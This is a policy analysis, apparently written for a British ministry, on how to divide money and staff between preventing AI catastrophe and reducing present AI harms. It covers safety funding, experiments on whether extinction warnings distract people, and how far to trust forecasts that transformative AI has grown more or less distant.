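People are scarcer than money. The number of people working full time at AI safety organisations rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, a little over half of whom did technical research. The count leaves out many academics who work on safety without calling it that. It also includes about 30 people at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly work on present harms, so it doesn't fully separate the two fields. Training programmes expected to turn out more than 2,000 fellows in 2026, though many of them will need experience before they can lead projects.

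Safety is a small part of the work inside the companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, likened investment in safety roles to "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's count as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The count is rough because companies differ in what they call safety work. If we assume, for illustration, that each of these employees costs $1 million a year including computing, the four companies would be spending under $400 million on safety staff, about a fifth of what philanthropists expect to give.

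Foundations have promised far less for present harms. The largest coalition is Humanity AI, in which ten American foundations have committed $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. That is $100 million a year, spread across the arts, work, democracy, education and security. The coalition began with $8 million for its first group of grantees and $10 million for an open call, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). AI Now and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which works on civil rights, each received $500,000. Data & Society is leading a $3 million project to help communities influence how people build and use AI.

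Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10–30 million on making AI advances good for health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). That is at most 3% of what it expects to give to AI safety this year.

### Which problem is neglected?

Measured by foundation funding, present harms are more neglected than catastrophe prevention. The known safety funders expect to give about 18 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI has promised per year. Humanity AI is only one coalition, so a complete count would narrow the gap, but other foundations would have to give over $1.7 billion a year to close it. The claim that donors ignore catastrophe prevention relies on old figures.

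Public authorities, by contrast, devote more staff to present harms than to catastrophic risks. Police forces, courts, consumer protection agencies and data protection regulators already deal with fraud, discrimination and privacy, whether or not AI is involved. Britain's data protection regulator alone has about a thousand staff, nearly as many people as the whole AI safety field had in 2025. Most of the regulator's staff don't work on AI, but a fraud victim can at least complain to an existing authority. The public bodies that test advanced models for catastrophic risks each have dozens of specialists.

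The size of the possible loss also favours putting catastrophe first. The ministry valued the deaths of everyone in Britain at £140 trillion, so a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of £1.4 trillion, roughly a thousand times what philanthropists expect to give worldwide this year. A large expected loss doesn't prove that more money would help, because people may not know how to reduce the risk.

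Extra money may now achieve less for safety than the dollar totals suggest. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is what most limits its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, predicts that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff handle the whole $1.85 billion. If the ministry has an official who could judge alignment proposals well, that official's time may be worth more to the field than another £10 million.

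The same £10 million (about $13 million) would raise this year's philanthropic safety funding by less than 1%, or pay for about 26 grants the size of AI Now's.

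## Whether the two agendas compete for attention, money and law

Many people who study AI think that preventing catastrophe and reducing present harms don't have to compete, or at least compete much less than the public quarrel suggests. The ministry's calculations so far assume that every pound spent on the first is taken from the second.

### Why some people reject the choice

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that people use "near-term" and "long-term" to mean four things at once: how advanced an AI system is, how far into the future its effects reach, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they could be. A problem can be near on one scale and far on another, as the placings below illustrate, though they are rough guesses.

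| Problem | AI it requires | How long the effects last | How certain | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning scams | Today's | Years | Very | Ruined savings |
| Surveillance by face recognition | Today's | Perhaps generations | Fairly | A government nobody can oppose |
| Help with making a biological weapon | Today's or slightly better | Generations | Disputed | Millions of deaths |
| Permanent loss of control | Far more advanced | For ever | Disputed | Extinction |

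A later date for transformative AI mainly affects the last row. Governments could do lasting damage through surveillance with systems they already own, so the ministry has no reason to worry less about surveillance just because its median forecast has moved to 2045.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also show how the usual labels lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't assume it would come soon. Their actual disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger now.

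None of this increases the ministry's budget. Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that work on extreme problems is somewhat in tension with work on well-understood ones, and that beliefs about AI progress matter, since someone who expects slow progress may think there is time to solve today's problems first. Whether to do so is the ministry's original question, which the four scales help to state but do not answer.

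Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, responded to a *Nature* editorial calling for less talk of AI doomsday. He asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since sensible regulation has to deal with both. His main principle is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He roughly estimates that commercial aviation has one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk to accept from AI that could end the species.

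That is a good argument against spending nothing on catastrophe, but it doesn't show whether the ministry should spend a tenth of its budget on it or nine tenths. Price admits that time and money are finite and that somebody has to choose, and he recommends planning for both risks together to avoid inefficient specialisation. That might let the ministry do more with its money, but it would still have to divide the money between the two risks.

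Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) made the bolder claim, in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, that AI already in use can make an existential catastrophe more likely. A *risk factor*, such as a war between great powers, raises the chance of such a catastrophe without being one itself. One of their pathways is international rivalry, because governments that fear falling behind in AI may cooperate less and neglect safety precautions. Another is the power of technology companies. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site until the two sides reached a deal. Governments may find it similarly hard to make an AI company delay a dangerous model.

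Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call this a hypothesis and don't estimate the size of the effects, which the ministry needs to know. In the ministry's earlier comparison, before allowing for crowding, fraud work was worth £3 per pound spent, and a programme that cut the risk of catastrophe by one in a million was worth £5.40 if AI arrived in 2045. Work on a present harm with the same £3 of direct benefit would match that programme if it also reduced the risk of catastrophe by about 44% as much. Reducing companies' power to defy governments might conceivably do that, but refunding scam victims would reduce the risk far less.

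### Public attention

Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, a causal claim that researchers can test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people and registering their hypotheses in advance. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February 2024; 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May; and 4,800 Americans in June.

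Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, that presented AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

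The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses, some of which would probably have passed that threshold by chance otherwise.

| What people rated | Experiment | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
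|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | +0.28 (scale of 1 to 5) | under 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.25 (1 to 5) | 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.31 (1 to 10) | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | +0.18 (1 to 5) | under 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 (1 to 5) | 0.22 |
| | Third | +0.14 (1 to 10) | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | +0.36 (1 to 10) | 0.37 |
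| | Third | +0.07 (1 to 10) | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | −0.42 (1 to 10) | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 (1 to 10) | 0.67 |

The warnings made people more willing to believe that AI could cause an existential disaster, but didn't consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. People still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. But the third experiment was larger and found a slight rise, and its figures make a true fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter even if it were real.

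A bigger limitation is that these are ratings. A person can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislature has to divide its time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. The reported tests also run in only one direction, so they don't show whether stories about biased software make people care less about extinction. Hoes is suitably modest in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

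In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms, and found the argument largely unsupported. They rely on a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance. He looked at policy, web searches, social media followings and grants after existential risk became front-page news that spring. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical-sized swing) in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and an equal rise in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald considered this weak evidence, since other events could have moved several of these searches at once.

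In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages might move people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people had to pick the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk did worst overall, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six themes.

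Choosing a message in a survey is very different from writing to a politician. In the researchers' focus groups, people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey also had only three messages per theme, so a single unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

Still, the survey and the experiments are reasonably consistent. Warnings of extinction don't seem to reduce the public's concern about present harms, and when people have to choose, they put present harms first. If anything, campaigners against catastrophe have more reason to worry about losing public attention than campaigners against present harms do.

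### Money

Grunewald found no sign that groups working on present harms were struggling to raise money in 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. But foundations take months to approve grants, so that spring's headlines may have had little influence on the decision.

Philanthropic funding for AI safety has since grown far larger than the known funding for present harms, but the two agendas seem to have competed only mildly for philanthropic money so far. Most of the safety money comes from donors who chose that problem years ago, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have funded work on biased hiring software.

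Within a single budget, money spent on one agenda cannot go to the other, whatever the public thinks. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes grants of up to £200,000 for protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping control of highly capable systems. Research on bias in welfare decisions would be hard to fit under any of those headings.

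### Expert time

The two agendas can compete for staff, because the time an official spends testing whether a model will write scam messages can't also be spent testing whether it will evade its developer's controls. The clearest known case is the British institute that tests advanced models.

The institute's original remit included bias and misinformation, but its remit and name changed in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but also quoted the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that its work "won't change". In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for the harms the government's institute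 had dropped. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as a competition for ways to make AI fairer.

The government kept the risks it could describe as matters of security, whether present or future, and bias was not one of them. Catastrophe therefore did not quite push out present harms. The same announcement created a team to work with the Home Office on crime, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and the institute's list also included fraud. Both are present harms. Kyle also acknowledged in his letter that the models themselves might be dangerous. AI Now (2025) saw a turn towards defence and warned that using frontier models for national security brings its own risks.

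The renaming came three days after a summit in Paris where the emphasis had also shifted. Governments had called their 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit, and three of its four discussions of risk were related to existential risk. They called the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The final declaration promoted inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The Independent reported Britain's complaint that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and left out harder questions about national security.

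Catastrophe lost some of the prominence it had at Bletchley, but people worried about present harms gained little from this. Fortune (2025) reported the British institute's change of name alongside that week's calls to stop being risk-averse, and quoted Kyle on the need to "unleash AI and grow the economy". A government that mainly wants growth can neglect both agendas.

Expert time is probably the hardest resource for the two agendas to share. If the ministry has 30 good testers working on catastrophe and moves ten of them to fraud, the work on catastrophe loses a third of its hours. Some of the testers' methods would serve both purposes, but not all. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the distraction argument, concede that removing bias from training data might not reduce existential risk. More money wouldn't quickly solve the shortage of experts. The Business, Innovation, Science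 and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, credits the institute's work so far to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and calls for the government to protect both.

### Legislative time

Lawmakers can cover several subjects in one measure, so their time is easier to share between the two agendas than a tester's. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the safety of the most powerful models. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who used to argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, said in 2025 that he had been wrong. He thinks the safety and ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since that order, though they are generally unwilling to work together. Both camps lost ground when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

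California's legislature passed bills for both agendas in 2024. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, Governor Newsom signed several on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. He cited the burden on the state's AI companies and the bill's omission of smaller, specialised models, which he thought might prove just as disruptive. He therefore used other risks as an argument against a law on catastrophe, whereas critics usually worry that talk of catastrophe will block laws on ordinary harms.

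The EU's AI Act covers both agendas. Its rules for general-purpose models already apply, while its rules to protect job applicants from biased hiring software have been postponed. The postponement had little to do with fear of superintelligence, but it shows that including a present harm in a law does not guarantee equal treatment.

Lawsuits may bring the two agendas closer together. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged, among other things, that the company rushed the model's safety testing. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit, and rose only with news of such deaths. They argue that the remedies for this kind of harm, such as testing before release, independent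 audits and legal liability, would also help against catastrophe.

That spillover is plausible, but they say it isn't automatic. A government could respond to a teenager's death by setting an age limit for chatbots and then consider the matter closed. That limit might protect children, but it wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model that its own staff couldn't control.

Britain may soon provide a better test of whether the two agendas compete, because two parliamentary committees asked for new AI laws in the autumn of 2026. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator. It credited the government with reducing some risks, "especially around national security", but found that people whose rights AI violates often cannot get redress. Two months later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade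 Committee listed ten gaps in the country's protection against AI. It wanted legal powers to examine models before release and halt dangerous ones, as well as better redress and a framework of digital rights.

The two lists overlap most on liability. The human rights committee complains that powerful developers pass responsibility to the businesses that use their systems, even when the developers are better placed to prevent harm. A law that prevented this could help a worker flagged for discipline by faulty software, and it would also give developers a reason to properly test models that are more dangerous.

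How much the two agendas compete for legislative time depends a good deal on whether ministers put them in one bill or two. If there are two bills, one may wait years. A single bill can advance both agendas in the same session, though the bargaining may then shift to clauses that serve only one of them, such as limits on face recognition in public places or a power to stop the release of a model.

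## How far to trust a report that timelines have lengthened

The ministry has so far taken its advisers' new median of 2045 at face value. But forecasters often change their minds. Between August 2025 and November 2026, several of the best-known forecasters moved their dates later and then earlier again. A ministry that reorganised its staff after the first change might not have finished before the second.

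### The swing of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people had expected a leap and were disappointed by what they saw as a modest improvement. On the first day, a fault in the software that picks which version answers also made the model look worse than it was. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong. He pointed out that the leading models had similar abilities, so no company was pulling ahead of the others through self-improvement. That was a fair description of August 2025, but weak evidence about when self-improvement might start.

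GPT-5 performed better in measurements than its reviews suggested. METR found that the model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. OpenAI's o3, released that April, could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. The improvement was roughly in line with the existing trend.

Some forecasters still moved their dates back. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts are the easiest to follow because he publishes them so often.

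| When he gave the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Some years before *AI 2027* | AI that can do 99% of remote jobs | Median of 2027 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

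An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than give it up. A superhuman AI researcher would also let the company do without even the world's best human researchers. So the date Kokotajlo forecast in November for the harder milestone was earlier than the date he had forecast in April for the easier one.

These changes were based on both data and impressions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cited new measurements suggesting that the length of coding task AI could handle was doubling every four months or so, faster than they had thought. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A forecaster's impression of a single model is much the same kind of evidence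 whether it is good or bad.

Estimates of past progress also changed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as in their scenario. By July, more data had raised that estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them, but they changed those timelines sharply less than three months later.

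News reports can also misstate how a forecast has changed. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, which publishes this group's work, published a post "correcting common misunderstandings" about how its timelines had moved.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The sharp change in November followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers.

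Their best published evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much researchers' labour would have to speed up to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's abilities depend on algorithms and on training computation. If computation keeps growing at its usual pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments, and if those matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about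 ten because researchers working faster also run out of easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. If the gains compound, Cotra's admittedly naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

A careful ministry should be as sceptical of this news as of the reviews of GPT-5. The figure of 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses of the data, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a good deal on trust. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

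However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found. He also concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the company's internal models are included. The ministry's advisers presumably see only released models, so they could easily mistake a year with few releases for a year of slow AI progress.

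### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they promised in six months generally took six to eighteen.

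Todd expected faster AI progress than most and still greatly underestimated it. In August 2025, the month GPT-5 was released, he predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

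Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024, but nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two trends. That was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster trend held and his forecasts were too slow. Over the next 18 months, forecasters might make the opposite mistake and predict progress that is too fast. Those who expected little effect on employment and economic output were also right.

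In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes one of the larger changes of mind. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him because AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and combining ideas from different areas, and researchers can test the results. Ord had objected that there was little evidence of AI asking profound new mathematical questions. Patel answers that this matters less for AI research, where companies mainly want to know which methods work.

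Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, still doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that AI could keep improving itself long enough to pack ten years of progress into six months. In his debate with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel, he said they disagreed mainly about how far AI could improve itself with a fixed amount of computing and data. But his median of 2040 for full automation is earlier than the 2045 he once gave for remote work alone, so even one of the best-known holders of long timelines has probably shortened his.

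### Planning with broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues against choosing between short and long timelines. When well-informed people have disagreed for years, he says, anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others are wrong. His own 80% interval therefore stretches to a hundred years.

The swing of 2025 and 2026 also supports his warning that the uncertainty probably won't be resolved before planners have to act. After fifteen months of remarkable new evidence, two experts in the same debate still gave dates of 2027 and 2040, though for somewhat different milestones.

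This doesn't rule out slow projects. If a project achieves nothing until it is finished and is worthless after transformative AI arrives, then

*share of value kept = 1 − chance that AI arrives before the project pays off*

If there is a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, as Ord estimates, a five-year project keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord gives the example of writing a book. After publishing *The Precipice* in 2020, he thought there wasn't time for another one to matter, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

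The ministry can do the same calculation for a five-year training programme that starts in January 2027. Under its advisers' new forecast, the chance of arrival before the end of 2031 is about 21%, so the programme keeps about 79% of its value, compared with about 58% under the old forecast. The later date makes the programme more attractive, but a good one might well have been worth starting even under the old forecast.

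One reader of the essay accepted the wide range but replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. The reader gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Early scenarios are riskier, and they are easier to plan for because less will have changed. Work that prepares for early arrival also tends to be useful if AI comes late, whereas work that prepares for late arrival is less likely to help if AI comes early.

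That last point applies well to testing and computer security, but less well to plans built around today's companies and politicians. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading companies may have changed and China may be ahead in chips. He and the reader disagree less about governments than about AI safety specialists, because he thinks governments hedge far too little against AI arriving early, while specialists may already be betting too heavily on it.

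### What one disappointing result is worth

The advisers moved their median from 2032 to 2045 by lowering the chance that present methods are enough from two in three to one in four. In odds, that is a fall from 2 to 1/3. The rule for updating odds is

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if present methods are enough ÷ chance of it if a discovery is missing)*

So the disappointing results had to be six times as likely if a discovery is missing as if it isn't. A product launch is unlikely to be such strong evidence, because companies oversell and software breaks whether or not a discovery is missing. Suppose a launch like GPT-5's had a 40% chance of disappointing people if present methods are enough, and a 60% chance if they aren't. The odds that present methods are enough then fall only from 2 to 1.33, the chance of arrival by the end of 2032 falls from 50% to 44%, and the median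 moves to about 2035.

Three years is about a quarter of the advisers' move to 2045, so they would need four or five separate disappointments of that strength to justify all of it. Ten newspaper articles about the same launch count as one disappointment. The ministry should ask the advisers which results changed their minds, and how many of those results came from the same few models.

### Two ways to be wrong

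Whatever the advisers answer, the ministry can make either of two mistakes.

| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| **Ministry moves resources to present harms** | Mistake: prevention is weaker when people need it, and the experts have left | Sound: more people get protection now, and others have time to work on prevention |
| **Ministry leaves resources where they are** | Sound: staff and plans are in place | Mistake: people suffer harm the ministry could have prevented, and its warnings look foolish |

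Both mistakes do some permanent damage. A government can refund a pensioner's stolen savings, but it can't bring back a teenager who died after a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts. The mistakes differ mostly in scale and in whether anyone gets another chance. A ministry that neglects fraud for five years can do better in the sixth, but nobody could do better after extinction or a permanent loss of control.

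Money moved by mistake is fairly easy to move back if there is some warning, but people are much harder to get back. Ten testers who have left for other careers may not return, and their replacements would need years of practice.

Leaving resources in place costs money and damages credibility. Ord says most people hear a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many people took *AI 2027* for a sharp prediction. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters can't avoid this problem. If they give a 25% chance of arrival by 2032, then three times out of four it won't have happened by then, and officials who have heard several such warnings may ignore a later one that matters.

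One of Ord's readers thought the scenario should have used a later year for this reason. Another replied that it is prudent to warn people about a serious danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. Ord suggests saying that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This seems a reasonable compromise, since a minister could still defend the statement in 2031 if arrival hadn't happened by then.

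### How far to move, and how easily to move back

Let *q* be the chance that AI arrives early, *G* what the ministry gains by moving a pound if it arrives late, and *L* what it loses by moving that pound if it arrives early. Let *c* be the share of the moved resources that the ministry could call back in time to be useful. Moving is worthwhile if

*(1 − q) × G > q × (1 − c) × L*

In the table, "early" means arrival by the end of 2032. The table shows the highest ratio of loss to gain at which moving is still justified.

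| Chance of arrival by the end of 2032 | Ministry can call back nothing | Half | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (old forecast) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 44% (after one disappointing launch) | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 25% (new forecast) | 3 | 6 | 15 |

In the ministry's earlier example, a pound spent on fraud prevention saved £3. A pound spent on preventing catastrophe was worth £11.70 if AI arrived in 2032 and £1.70 if it arrived in 2045, assuming everyone else spent £2 billion a year. Moving a pound from catastrophe prevention to fraud prevention gains £1.30 if AI arrives in 2045 but loses £8.70 if it arrives in 2032, so the loss is 6.7 times the gain.

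On those figures, a permanent move is a mistake even under the new forecast. A move that the ministry can mostly reverse is clearly worthwhile under the new forecast and close to break-even after a single disappointing launch. Being able to recover 80% of the money multiplies the acceptable loss by five, while the whole change in the forecast multiplies it by three. The ministry also has more control over how much money it can recover than over the forecast.

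If the advisers' evidence is mostly one bad launch, the ministry should move roughly a quarter of what the full change would justify, starting with its weakest prevention projects, where *L* is smallest. It could fund fraud work through one-year grants and lend testers to the fraud team for fixed periods, keeping their old posts open. It should agree in advance which results would make it recall the testers, and check for those results every few months, since Kokotajlo's forecast changed sharply between August and November. If separate lines of evidence continue to support a later date, it can move more. It should be slowest to break up the testing team or let incident reporting lapse, because it couldn't quickly rebuild either if the forecast changed again.

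The same caution applies when forecasts shorten. An official who read METR's assessment in November 2026 had good reason to move money towards preparing for early arrival, but much less reason to cancel every doctoral grant, because Erdil may still be right.
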